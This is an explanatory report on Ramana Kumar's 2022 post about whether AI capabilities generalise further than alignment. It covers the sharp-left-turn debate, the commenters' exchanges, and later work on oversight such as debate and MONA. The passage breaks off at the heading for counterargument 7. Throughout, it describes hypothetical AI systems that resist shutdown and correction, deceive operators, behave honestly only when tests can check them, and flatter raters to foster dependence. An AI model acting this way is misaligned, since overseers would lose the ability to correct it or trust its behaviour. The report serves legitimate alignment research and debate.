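# Ramana Kumar's "Will Capabilities Generalise More?" and the dispute over the sharp left turn

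## The claim and what Kumar's post did with it

On 29 June 2022, Ramana Kumar, then a researcher on DeepMind's alignment team, published "Will Capabilities Generalise More?" on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical AI safety. In the post he set out arguments for and against a claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made earlier that month.

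Yudkowsky and Soares claim that once an AI system's capabilities start to generalise far, its alignment will not generalise as far. Soares calls the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn". A system's capabilities are its abilities to predict, plan and get results. Its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its designers or users intend. Either property generalises if it carries over to situations unlike those the system was trained on.

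The worry is about a system that stays competent outside its training but stops aiming for what its designers wanted, because it could then pursue the wrong goal effectively. A system that also lost its competence would mostly just fail to work.

### Item 21 of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky made the claim in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022). Its 43 numbered points are meant to explain why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone if development continues on its present course. He would count it as a success if a powerful AGI did its job with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

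Two earlier points in the list explain why generalisation matters so much. Developers cannot teach alignment by letting a lethally dangerous system act, watching whether it kills or deceives its operators, and correcting it afterwards (item 10). They have to train at a level where mistakes are survivable and then rely on the result at a level where they are not. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. Capabilities have to generalise across the same shift, since nobody can let a system practise through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology (item 11).

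In item 21, Yudkowsky gives his reasons for expecting capabilities to generalise more easily than alignment. He starts with beliefs. Questions such as what the environment is like, or which actions will have which effects, have a single answer or a narrow group of answers. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the system's parameters step by step, then corrects the belief. It corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs in the same way. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back".

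In his account, goals get no such correction. Many different goals are internally consistent, and a system could settle on any of them. If a system's goal fits the loss on every case its developers test but departs from their intentions on a wider range of cases, the system behaves faultlessly in training, so training has nothing to correct. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment once capabilities start to generalise far, and he calls this "the central result". He and Soares both illustrate it with human evolution, in which selection for reproduction produced a species that reached the Moon and invented contraception.

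The statement is conditional. It gives no date for when capabilities will start to generalise far, and a system that behaves well before that point does not contradict it.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

Soares named the idea in *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn*. The forum's index page on the subject, *Sharp Left Turn*, dates the post to 15 June 2022. A later research report, also titled *Sharp Left Turn*, gives July, probably because MIRI later posted a copy on its own site. The June date is correct for the original post, which had been on the forum for two weeks when Kumar responded.

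Soares expects that some team will eventually have an AI that generalises well enough, and far enough from its training, to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need specific training for its most impressive feats. At the same time, its alignment would turn out to be shallow.

To show how this would look from inside a lab, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in many video games and simulations, and succeeds in getting them to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. It also trains them to let certain game characters remove them from play, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for keeping their side effects small. When trained on moral dilemmas, the systems learn to answer them as well as any other sort of question. The staff conclude from these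 results that alignment was easy.

Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training generalises because it makes the system's thinking more accurate. The shutdown training does not generalise, and the system starts to avoid being switched off and deceives its operators where that helps.

Soares's explanation is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". Many different training tasks push a system towards the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, much as many different sums about apples rest on the same arithmetic. A system that developers push far enough slides into the well. But the well leaves the system's objective as what Soares calls a free parameter, and no comparable pull draws that objective towards what the designers want. The slide also threatens corrigibility,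 a system's willingness to be corrected, redirected or shut down. Staying switched on is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans well has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal, and a trained habit of compliance now stands in the way of its plans.

Soares says that by a sharp left turn he means something more like intelligence "general enough to be dangerous" than recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent. Recursive self-improvement is one way a sharp left turn could happen, but Soares points out that people outstrip every other animal without being able to redesign their own minds. He compares the technical problem of alignment to mastering any other scientific field, and doesn't think it is freakishly hard. He says he is pessimistic because he sees almost nobody working on the hard parts.

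Soares also addressed the objection that the claim is unfalsifiable. Good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects systems to improve on such measures before the turn. He might be reassured by a technical understanding of intelligence, or by seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify the thresholds beforehand. He conceded that people already have most of the advance evidence he expects, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. This is awkward for a forecast and makes the theoretical argument more important, but Soares wrote that he was summarising his point flatly and not arguing for it.

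### Kumar's list

Kumar wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had not given particularly detailed arguments for the claim, so he collected the ones he could find or think of and spent "a few hours' effort" developing them. He thanked Vikrant Varma, Victoria Krakovna, Mary Phuong, Rory Grieg, Tim Genewein and Rohin Shah for help with the writing or for contributing arguments. In *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, Krakovna (2022) later included the post in a collection of the team's writing on how AI might go wrong.

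The post lists nine numbered arguments under "For" and seven under "Against", most of them a one-sentence heading followed by a short paragraph. Some are theoretical, such as the idea that intelligence has a shorter description than alignment does. Others appeal to economic incentives, evolution or experience with trained models. Kumar pointed out a few connections between the arguments. For instance, he noted that his seventh argument in favour, on the simplicity of the world compared with human values, directly opposes his third argument against, on how little a system needs to learn to be aligned.

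Kumar did not weigh the arguments, assign them probabilities or give a verdict. He listed nine for the claim and seven against, but their strength is so uneven that the count cannot settle the matter. He asked readers to improve the arguments and add their own. One commenter replied that none of the nine quite captured the main argument for the claim, and Kumar asked how to phrase it as a heading for the list.

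### Three claims inside one

Six weeks later, Kumar and three of his helpers published *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022). They divided the sharp left turn into three claims, with two optional additions that make the danger greater, and matched most of them to points in Yudkowsky's list.

| Claim | Content | Supporting points in Yudkowsky's list |
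|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities generalise far, to many domains | 22: general intelligence has a simple core |
| 1a (optional) | Capabilities in different domains generalise at the same time | 15: fast gains break many safeguards at once |
| 1b (optional) | The change is a sudden transition, not a continuous one | None given |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition | 22: alignment has no simple core; 23: corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning |
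| 3 | People cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align it | 4: the world cannot just decide not to build AGI |

To generalise in this scheme, a system must perform well in domains that nobody optimised it for in training, without tuning for each one. This condition matters because nobody will deliberately train a system to disempower humanity, so any ability to do that would have to come from broader capabilities.

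Krakovna and colleagues suggested several ways Claim 1 could come true. In most of them, a system learns or reasons outside the training process, as human culture develops outside genetic evolution and much faster. A system might write notes to itself and build on them, or training might find a general method of learning that replaces a collection of narrow tricks. For the sudden version, Claim 1b, they described a bottleneck in which a system improves steadily at many skills but lacks one that would let it use the others together, and then acquires it. Their first example of such a skill is situational awareness, the system's understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work. Claim 3 could come true if people fail to notice the change, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or if they notice but don't make progress on alignment in time.

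Kumar's question is mainly about Claim 2. He assumes that capabilities will at some point generalise far, and asks whether alignment will generalise with them. Some of his counterarguments also challenge Claim 1, by giving reasons to doubt that jumps will be sharp or that capable systems must pursue goals at all. Claim 3 is largely outside the scope of his question.

Kumar's question only roughly matches Claim 2. He compared how far alignment and capabilities generalise, whereas Claim 2 is about whether alignment techniques stop working. Even if alignment generalised less far than capabilities at every step, the old techniques could still suffice, provided the steps were small and developers could reapply the techniques after each one. Claim 2 was also the least developed part of Krakovna and colleagues' analysis. They proposed mechanisms for far generalisation and for sudden change, but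 left the mechanisms by which alignment techniques would fail to a future post.

### What the DeepMind team thought

On the same day, 12 August 2022, Krakovna published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members of the team had anonymously rated Yudkowsky's points on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Item 21 and item 22, on the simple core of intelligence, were among the most controversial. The team agreed far more that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, and that methods that solve the problems people want solved will also solve problems they would rather leave alone.

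Item 21 has only two comments. One commenter agreed outright and thought the point was similar to items 8 and 15. The other mostly agreed that the claim holds by default, but was hopeful because people can manage to generalise alignment, so an AGI might too.

The doubts appear under neighbouring items. Under item 12, on the gap between lower and higher levels of intelligence, one respondent mostly disagreed because the point relied on the sharp left turn, "which doesn't seem that likely to me". Under item 10, another asked why anyone should count on alignment generalising to dangerous situations when developers could optimise directly for what they want in those situations. Two comments on item 22 questioned whether alignment lacks a simple core. One respondent thought "help this agent" seemed like a fairly simple core, and another thought that a system with alignment as an attractor might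 exist, which Soares denies.

The ratings are a crude measure. Some respondents rated Yudkowsky's original text and others rated a short summary, which for item 21 gave only the conclusion and left out the reasoning about beliefs and goals. Krakovna also reported that people often accepted a point as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it, which produced many ratings near the middle. She would have preferred separate scores for these two questions.

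Krakovna revisited this work when the forum reviewed its posts from 2022. The review's voting results appeared in February 2024. She had not repeated the survey, but she guessed that the team's opinion had stayed about the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement. She also remarked that the language models of the time seemed to pursue goals less single-mindedly than she would have expected from models that capable.

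Krakovna still endorsed the three-claim breakdown, but now saw the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat model that she, Kumar and six others had described in November 2022. In that model, the trouble comes from specification gaming, where a system exploits a gap between what its designers rewarded and what they meant, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Together they lead to a system that seeks power for ends its designers do not share. This requires Claims 1 and 3, but does not require capabilities to generalise all at once or suddenly. It probably needs only a weaker version of Claim 2, in which alignment techniques fail in some way on more capable systems, for example because tools for inspecting a model miss deceptive reasoning. In the strong version, the techniques fail because they are fundamentally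 inadequate to the change in capability, but Krakovna thought most failures would have other causes.

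## Arguments that capabilities generalise further

Seven of Kumar's nine arguments for the claim describe a mechanism that would make capabilities carry over to new situations more easily than alignment. Several of these depend on one another. The other two, arguments 5 and 6, appeal to evidence from human evolution and from demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

### Short descriptions and free goals (arguments 1, 3 and 7)

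Argument 1 is that general intelligence has a much shorter description than alignment. Kumar supposes that simple "laws of intelligence" underlie broad competence, and that no equally simple laws exist for corrigibility or for doing what the principal (the person a system acts for) means. Many search processes have a simplicity prior, a tendency to find solutions with short descriptions first. Such a process would find a good approximation of general intelligence before a good approximation of alignment. Kumar applies the argument to research and development as a whole, so it also covers researchers who try simple ideas first.

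Argument 7 is the same comparison applied to knowledge. Relatively simple laws are enough to predict and control the world, whereas the principles behind what people value are complicated. Kumar thinks the processes people use to work out what is good are complicated too. If so, learning those processes would not be much simpler for a system than learning human values directly.

An invented example illustrates how much a difference in length can matter. Suppose a learning process starts by giving every possible goal a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the goal's description in bits. Two goals fit everything in training so far. One is the goal the designers intend, and the other is a rival with a description 20 bits shorter. If the rival's length is L, the ratio of the intended goal's weight to the rival's is:

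2^(−(L+20)) / 2^(−L) = 2^(−20) = 1/1,048,576

The intended goal starts out about a million times less likely than the rival because of a difference of only twenty bits, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters of English.

Training can overcome this handicap if it includes cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. If each such case doubles the odds in favour of the intended goal, ten cut the odds against it to 1,024 to one, twenty make the goals equally likely, and thirty put the odds at 1,024 to one in its favour. Cases where both goals lead to the same behaviour leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Designers therefore need cases that separate the intended goal from its rivals, but they may not know what the rivals are.

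The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the description length of intelligence or of human values. Gradient descent also favours simple solutions only roughly. A goal's description length depends on what a system already knows, so a system that knows a lot about people might need few extra bits to pick out "what these people want". This is the basis for the reply that alignment needs only a pointer. The "help this agent" suggestion from one of Kumar's colleagues also counts against the part of argument 1 about corrigibility.

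In argument 3, Kumar says that many design paths lead to essentially one destination, a system with strong capabilities, but that what those capabilities are aimed at depends on the path and the prior. This is the attractor well Soares described in *A central AI alignment problem*, with the goal as a free parameter. For example, two labs with different training data might produce systems that agree about physics and chemistry but pursue quite different goals. The argument does not depend on human values being complicated.

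Argument 3 by itself shows only that general ability does not determine the goal. Arguments 1 and 7 give a reason to expect the goal to differ from the intended one, because a process that favours short descriptions could settle on any of many simpler goals. Kumar wrote in 2022 that researchers neither understood this dependence on path and prior nor had much control over it. If a lab later learned how its choice of data and methods determines the resulting goal, it could set that goal deliberately.

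### Feedback (argument 2)

Argument 2 is a more cautious version of Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. Kumar allows for some feedback on both capabilities and alignment, but says the feedback on capabilities is more consistent and reliable. He argues that this stronger pressure produces strong and general capabilities first.

This argument led to the main exchange in the comments. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the list left out the main argument, though argument 2 came closest. He began by asking how anyone could build a feedback signal for alignment. A developer could use human approval, but Wentworth expects any such stand-in to fail once a system optimises for it hard enough. The usual answer is that developers will notice how the signal fails, fix it and repeat.

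Wentworth asked how developers would notice problems. Whatever they use to detect them is, in his view, the real feedback signal, because it governs the outermost loop, in which people design a system, examine it and design the next one. That signal is a flawed proxy, since people often cannot tell when or where something went wrong, even in hindsight. He concluded that aligning strong optimisers has to rest on something fundamentally different from feedback, although feedback might still play some part. He did not present this as proof that alignment is impossible.

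Kumar suggested a heading for this argument, that feedback can optimise capabilities but not alignment. Wentworth's version was that people who repeatedly design useful systems and fix their problems provide a robust feedback signal for capabilities, but not for alignment. He added a premise he had thought too obvious to state, that almost any feedback signal on a reasonably difficult task selects for capabilities because they help with nearly any goal.

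Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, strongly disagreed. He took "feedback signal" to include reward, the score that reinforcement learning uses to make behaviour more or less likely. On his account, reward changes how an AI thinks, but the AI need not pursue reward. He therefore judged a reward signal by whether it builds the right patterns of thought, not by whether it would be safe to maximise.

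In Turner's example, a trainer asks an AI whether it hates dogs, and it says yes. The trainer then asks whether it admitted to hating dogs, and it says no. The trainer penalises the lie, which weakens the patterns of thought that produced it. The AI might learn to be honest wherever a human would lie, or it might learn something quite alien. Turner sees the key question in alignment as how to choose reinforcement that reliably produces the kind of thinking people want.

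Kumar tried to mediate by writing an imaginary dialogue between the two positions. In it, Turner's side pointed out that an AI's picture of the world might not include the source of its feedback, in which case the AI could not be pursuing high feedback. The other side accepted this but asked what sort of mind would survive long selection for high feedback. If the optimiser works, the answer would seem to be one that knows where its feedback comes from and pursues high feedback. Kumar guessed that Turner would reply that no real training process searches every possible mind for the highest scorer.

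Turner rejected the inference that a working optimiser will produce a mind that pursues feedback. His counterexample was people, whose brains he regards as reinforcement learners in a relevant sense. People probably value something close to reward, but they do not generally organise their lives around maximising it.

Wentworth then explained that the signal he had meant was whatever a person ultimately looks at to judge how well the AI is doing, not reward. If developers use reward only to steer the AI's internals, his argument applies to the evidence they use to decide where to steer.

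After talking with Wentworth in person, Turner agreed with a claim he considered substantially different from the one he had first read. He accepted that developers cannot solve alignment by treating an AI as a black box and checking whether it behaves well. He also accepted that they cannot solve it by training a series of agents and adjusting the process according to how aligned each one seems, unless they have substantial theory to interpret the results. Turner still thought Wentworth's original comment had put this badly. He asked for a concrete story in which using human approval as a reward fails as horribly as Wentworth had said it obviously would.

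Argument 2 is stronger in the form that Turner accepted, because it requires only that developers have trouble seeing what they have made, not that an AI seeks reward. The harm this does depends on how much selection happens in the outer loop, where developers revise their training method. Gradient descent may adjust a model millions of times, while a lab might revise its method a few dozen times in response to what its staff notice, and a flawed measure does less harm when fewer choices depend on it. But staff who keep revising until they stop seeing problems will also accept a system whose problems they can no longer see.

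Wentworth gave another reason to distrust human judgement as a signal. What people say they want differs from what they prefer in hindsight, how happy they report being at the time and what their choices reveal, and all of these change over time. Another commenter replied that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, where mistakes would not be catastrophic, and that they reliably say they do not want to be killed. This is a fair answer if the aim is only to avoid disaster, but as the commenter acknowledged, people have to understand what a plan would do before they can reject it.

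### Correction as an obstacle (argument 4)

Argument 4 is about corrigibility. Plans that work in difficult domains have to anticipate obstacles or adapt to them. An attempt to change a plan's goal is also an obstacle to that plan, so Kumar expects capable planning to resist correction.

A system that has to deliver a chip design by Friday, for example, might learn to work around a failed server, a missing software licence and a supplier who doesn't answer. If an operator then decides to cancel the project, that threatens delivery in the same way the failed server did, and a general skill at removing such threats applies to both. Someone has to give the system a reason to treat the operator differently, and that reason has to hold up as the system gets better at working around obstacles.

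If this is right, better planning makes a system harder to correct. The gain in capability would weaken a property that the designers had trained in, as in Soares's story of the company whose systems unlearn their shutdown training. The arguments from description length and feedback, by contrast, could all be true even if a system's alignment improved, but more slowly than its capabilities.

The conflict depends on the system's goal. If its goal were to do whatever its operators currently want, a cancellation would be new information about the goal, and the system would have no reason to work around it. Designers would then have to instil that goal accurately, and the earlier arguments are reasons to expect this to be difficult. Argument 4 also assumes that the system plans towards outcomes, which conflicts with one of Kumar's counterarguments.

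### Effort and timing (arguments 8 and 9)

Argument 8 is that developers will put much more effort into capabilities than into alignment. Kumar gives two economic reasons. While systems are still fairly weak, improving their capabilities is more profitable than improving their alignment. Data about reality in general is also cheaper and more plentiful than data about any particular alignment target, such as records of which answers people prefer.

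The field that receives more effort will progress faster only if the returns to effort are comparable, a condition Kumar includes in his heading. If capabilities receive twenty times the effort, alignment keeps pace only if each unit of effort on it produces twenty times as much progress. Neglected fields sometimes offer unusually high returns because nobody has yet done the easy work. Kumar rules this out by assuming, based on his other arguments, that alignment is the harder problem. Argument 8 therefore worsens the outlook for alignment if those arguments are sound, but adds little if they are not. It also describes incentives, which could change if misbehaving systems became expensive for the companies that sell them.

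Argument 9 is that alignment techniques will be shallow and will not survive the transition to strong capabilities. They will be shallow because nobody has a principled understanding of alignment, and developers will have no chance to refine them on strongly capable systems. Kumar adds that if an advance in general reasoning causes a jump in a field such as psychology or bioengineering, it will probably cause a simultaneous jump in the system's ability to understand its training, deceive the people running it and evade shallow safeguards.

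For example, a developer might test a model's honesty by asking it questions the developer already knows the answers to and counting the lies. The result is informative if the model cannot tell a test from ordinary use. If it can, a perfect score could mean either that the model is honest or that it lies only when nobody can check. The developer's past success with the test came entirely from weaker models that could not tell the difference.

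Argument 9 assumes a large gap between the last system on which mistakes are survivable and the first on which they are not. The reply that progress will be smooth disputes this assumption. If the steps are small enough, a developer could find out that the honesty test had stopped working while the models were still too weak to do much harm.

### Self-repair: a restatement from 2026

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, addresses the same question with later training methods in mind. Its author doesn't claim the arguments are original, but the essay describes a mechanism missing from Kumar's list.

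The essay grew out of a comment on a short post that recommended alignment proposals avoid relying on "magic" generalisation. This is the unexplained assumption that what a model learns in training will carry over to situations where nobody can check it. Someone asked whether people have a special ingredient that lets them learn from few examples and generalise well. The author replied that such an ingredient probably exists, but by default it helps only capabilities.

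The essay's first main argument is that capabilities survive mistakes in the training environment. The environment is almost never what its designers think it is, because it contains wrong labels, software bugs and strategies that nobody considered. If engineers mean to train a model on weather records and accidentally use the Spanish Wikipedia, the model will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it may still come out knowing more and reasoning better. Even a model that learns to cheat a well-built checking system may need skill and persistence to do so.

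Alignment is a narrower target than capability, so the same mistakes do more damage to it. Human ratings may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. During maths training, a model with something like human empathy might spend a little effort wondering whether maths is a good use of its time, and so score slightly worse than a model with a stranger objective that keeps it fully focused. The author infers that a truly aligned model would often not get the best score, even on its training data. Trainers would then be selecting the wrong goal before any distribution shift.

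This goes further than argument 1. In the numerical illustration above, every case that separated the two goals favoured the intended one, and the designers struggled only to find enough of them. If the scoring has a systematic flaw, the separating cases favour the rival goal, so more training makes that goal more likely.

The essay's second main argument, which is not on Kumar's list, is that capable agents correct their own errors of skill but have no outside standard for correcting their values. For example, a quirk in the training data might teach a model that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with the digit 2. The model later gets a logarithm wrong in another task, and the answer conflicts with its other results or spoils a simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm. The model traces the error and repeats the calculation without the bias. No trainer has to step in, because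 the model needs correct logarithms to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

Suppose trainers try to teach a model to value niceness, but it can score a little higher by flattering the raters. It ends up valuing things that seem nice and wanting to make people psychologically dependent on it. As with the logarithms, it has learned a mixture of what the trainers wanted and something they did not. The model may notice the desire for dependence, but nothing in the world fails as the bridge simulation did. Whether it keeps the desire depends on what it already values. It might give up the flattery, but it might equally give up the niceness or merge the two into a new trait.

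The author considers the objection that a model could want to have the values its trainers intended, and would then correct itself towards them. He replies that trainers first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to govern the model's decisions, but this leaves open how clean is clean enough. He has given a reason to think that self-correction of values has no dependable direction, but this doesn't show that it always goes wrong. For example, a model with mostly good values might well decide to stop its flattery.

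The author notes that a model can repair its own skills only if the original flaw is small enough for it to think clearly about the flaw, and only if it can see that its actions are failing. A model can find out in seconds that a program is faulty, but not that a forecast about the next thirty years is wrong. The contrast between skills and values is therefore sharpest in fields where results come back quickly.

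The essay most strongly supports Kumar's argument 2. Kumar wrote about feedback from the training process, whereas the essay argues that a model keeps getting feedback on its skills from the real world after training ends, for as long as it is trying to get anything done. The essay also supports argument 3 by explaining why a goal that starts out wrong would tend to stay wrong or drift. It provides some of the support for argument 8 that Kumar had taken from other sources, because a model's own efforts produce part of the progress in capabilities, while people have to do all the work of alignment. The essay's reasoning doesn't require a sudden jump in ability or an AI that redesigns itself, so evidence of smooth progress would weaken it less than it would weaken argument 9.

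One participant in the original discussion was more hopeful about the special ingredient than the author was. If models could learn from far fewer examples, trainers could spend more time checking that each one did not reward the wrong thing. Values would still lack an outside standard, but there would be fewer errors to correct.

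## Arguments that alignment keeps pace

If models can repair their own skills but not their own values, people have to do all the work of alignment. Several of the seven arguments Kumar listed against the claim give reasons to expect that this work will be small or that AI will help with it. This report calls all seven counterarguments, so that their numbers aren't confused with those of the nine arguments in favour.

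### A pointer to what people want (counterarguments 3 and 5)

Counterargument 3 is that capability requires a lot of knowledge, whereas alignment requires only a pointer to part of that knowledge. If a system already understands what its users want, developers only have to make that its goal. Alignment would then take little extra work, and it would improve as the system's understanding improved. Kumar's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Training it cost millions of dollars, but fine-tuning it to summarise text, by training it further on a narrower set of examples, cost only thousands.

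Counterargument 5 is that some advances in capability have already brought advances in alignment. A model needs billions of tokens (words or parts of words) to become reasonably good at language, but only thousands of pieces of human feedback to direct that ability at a task. Kumar suggests that alignment might keep generalising alongside capabilities.

In these counterarguments, the relevant description length is the number of extra bits a system needs to pick out the right concept once it has a good model of the world. Suppose its world model contains 1,048,576 concepts, any of which could serve as a goal. Numbering them takes log₂(1,048,576) = 20 bits each. Specifying "what my users want" then takes 20 bits, however long a full account of it would be.

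But "what my users will approve of" and "what looks helpful to a rater" also take 20 bits to specify. The world model removes the penalty for complexity without favouring the intended goal over similar ones. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers could single out one concept among a million, if each answer ruled out half the remaining candidates. But even a few thousand pieces of feedback cannot distinguish between two goals that fit all of them equally well.

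Kumar's figures do not resolve this problem. A model fine-tuned on summaries of news articles will probably summarise other news articles well, whether it aims for accuracy or for high ratings, because raters can check a short article and tend to prefer accurate summaries. The two aims would lead to different summaries of a 900-page technical report that no rater has read. The small amount of fine-tuning needed is therefore evidence of good behaviour near the training data, whereas the dispute is about behaviour far from it. It also has a drawback, because if a few thousand examples can direct a model at one goal, a similar number may redirect it to another.

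### Millidge: judging is easier than producing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reverses Yudkowsky's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge started from a passing conjecture in a paper on training language models with human feedback. The conjecture was that a reward model, which scores answers as people would, usually generalises better than the model that produces the answers. Millidge concluded that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, and gave five reasons.

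The first comes from engineering practice. A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large model, and developers have never had to focus serious effort on it. This is the pointer argument again, with the large model supplying the knowledge. It shows that a reward model is easy to add, but not that its scores stay accurate in unfamiliar situations.

Second, a system can be cautious when judging outcomes. If it is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can treat it as bad and will generally do fine, but if it is unsure how to reach an outcome, it has to explore and handle its uncertainty in just the right way. Third, checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs. The comparison is weaker for real plans, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line from the page, while someone judging a plan to release a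 new microbe has to predict what the microbe will do.

Millidge's other two reasons are about people. Millidge thinks almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Young children also know what they want long before they can bring it about.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the optimists' point well in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People can thus give an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet. But Byrnes also gives an example that counts against Millidge's fourth reason. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in his view, the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs the benefits. The officials presumably don't want a pandemic either, but they misjudge the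 research, and an AI guided by their approval would learn to support it.

Millidge acknowledges that a reward model may still have weaknesses that another model can find and exploit, especially if that model is much more powerful and developers let it optimise directly for the score. Millidge also doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly by planning and partly by trained habit, and concludes only that AI systems are increasingly likely to *understand* human values as they become more capable. Soares could accept this, since the systems in his story also learn to answer moral questions well, but he doubts that they will act on the answers.

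Byrnes makes the same point against the optimists. He agrees that a robust motivation to be helpful can guide an AI in a wide range of situations. But an AI that keeps making discoveries also keeps changing its own concepts and the options open to it. Its motivation has to survive these changes, which nobody could have put in the training data.

### Preference data as correction (counterargument 2)

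Yudkowsky expected capabilities to pull ahead because he thought reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. Kumar's counterargument 2 is that developers correct goals too. They train models on data about what people prefer, and gradient descent reduces the loss on that data just as it reduces the loss on predictions about the world. Kumar calls the two forces "symmetrically powerful". Developers already put enormous effort into datasets that describe safe behaviour, and AI could help them produce more and better ones. He suggests that enough varied data could eventually constrain even superhuman systems.

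One commenter replied that the correction comes from the loss function, which doesn't capture what people really want. Deceiving human raters, for example, raises the ratings. Another commenter asked what it would mean for a reward to capture what someone wants. Someone answered with noughts and crosses as an example of a perfect match. The player using X gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, on the assumption that the designer wants X to win in as few turns as possible. But these rewards give a slow win the same total as a quick one, so they leave out the designer's preference for speed unless the training method also discounts later rewards. The questioner accepted that a perfect match was imaginable for a simple game and asked for a real-world example.

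The symmetry holds for the training procedure, which treats both kinds of data alike, but not for the source of the data. Trainers have to build the signal for human values deliberately, and *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that this is getting harder. As training moves towards long tasks that give models a lot of freedom, engineers find it harder to predict how a model with a given goal would behave, and so harder to design tasks that reward the right goal.

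AI-made data can also pass on the flaws of the model that wrote it. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans's work on models that learn from other models' output shows that removing the visibly bad examples may not be enough if the teacher model is misaligned. Its unwanted traits can survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until something triggers them, or appear in one student model but not another. More data helps only if the model that writes it is trustworthy, and making models trustworthy is part of what developers are trying to achieve.

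### AI overseers (counterargument 4)

Counterargument 4 is that developers can use new capabilities to check other AI systems. Scalable oversight methods do this by using AI to help people judge work they cannot judge alone. In one method, debate, two systems argue opposing sides of a question in front of a human judge. In another, recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate the next, more capable system. Kumar adds that overseers have advantages over the systems they oversee, because they can inspect a system's internals and test it in simulated situations.

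A supporter of these methods argued in the comments that a gain in ability strengthens both the system that might fool people and the assistant that helps them avoid being fooled. A critic replied that only human feedback can teach an assistant what counts as helping, so the assistant inherits the flaws in that feedback. The critic added that helping people see through a deception would almost always have to be easier than deceiving them, since a hostile system would look for the exceptions. The critic thought existing contests between deceivers and those who expose them show there will be plenty of exceptions.

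A Google DeepMind method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) shows what developers might have to give up for oversight. Rohin Shah, who helped with Kumar's post and now heads AGI safety and alignment at the company, described it in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. If an AI ran a business, ordinary reinforcement learning would reward it for the money the business eventually made, including money from tricks nobody had foreseen. Under MONA, an overseer predicts whether each step will be good for the business and rewards the AI according to that prediction. The AI can explain its plan, and other AI systems can help the overseer assess it.

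The AI then has no incentive to take a step whose benefit the overseer cannot see. But an overseer who understands neither can hardly tell a brilliant step from a clever cheat. Shah accepted that training the Go program AlphaGo this way would have held it back, because human graders would have marked down its best unexpected moves. He thinks better overseers could recover much of the lost performance, and guesses that for current models the more detailed feedback might even improve results, though people would have to supply much more of it. Alignment keeps pace here partly because developers limit capabilities to what an overseer can follow, and a competitor may reject that limit.

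### Practical minds (counterarguments 1 and 6)

The systems people build may not be capable planners with replaceable goals. According to counterargument 1, perfectly optimal intelligence would need an impossible amount of computation, and feasible systems may be easier to align. Their thinking might not divide neatly into goals and abilities, and they might be less inclined to pursue aims such as staying switched on.

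*Orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of another argument by Millidge, explains why a system needs more computation if it keeps its goal separate from its abilities. Such a system has to search for a good plan whenever it acts. A system built around one kind of task can produce an action in a single pass, reuse recurring patterns and ignore features of the world that are irrelevant to its reward. Full separation is one extreme of a trade-off, and how far future systems move towards it depends on how steeply the required computation rises.

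If this is right, it undermines the argument that a generally capable system could have any goal, but it also weakens the pointer argument, which requires a goal that developers can set without rebuilding the rest of the system. A system whose aims are spread through thousands of trained habits has no single pointer to adjust. Either counterargument could be right, but they describe different kinds of system, so an optimist cannot rely fully on both for the same one.

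Counterargument 6 is that capability may not require strong goals. People care about many things and mostly don't try to remake the world for one simple objective. In the earlier 80,000 Hours interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah mentioned this muddle-headedness as one of three observations that made him a little more optimistic. Kumar also points to tools such as a physics simulator or a chip designer, whose work is so narrow that the question of goals hardly arises. Such tools might be valuable enough to satisfy the demand for AI while governments and companies agree not to build systems that pursue goals.

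People are a mixed example, however, because they plan for decades and push other species aside despite their inconsistent wants. The second half of the argument requires an agreement that companies have little commercial reason to make. They increasingly train models on long tasks that reward persistence, because customers want AI that finishes whole projects.

### Small steps (counterargument 7)

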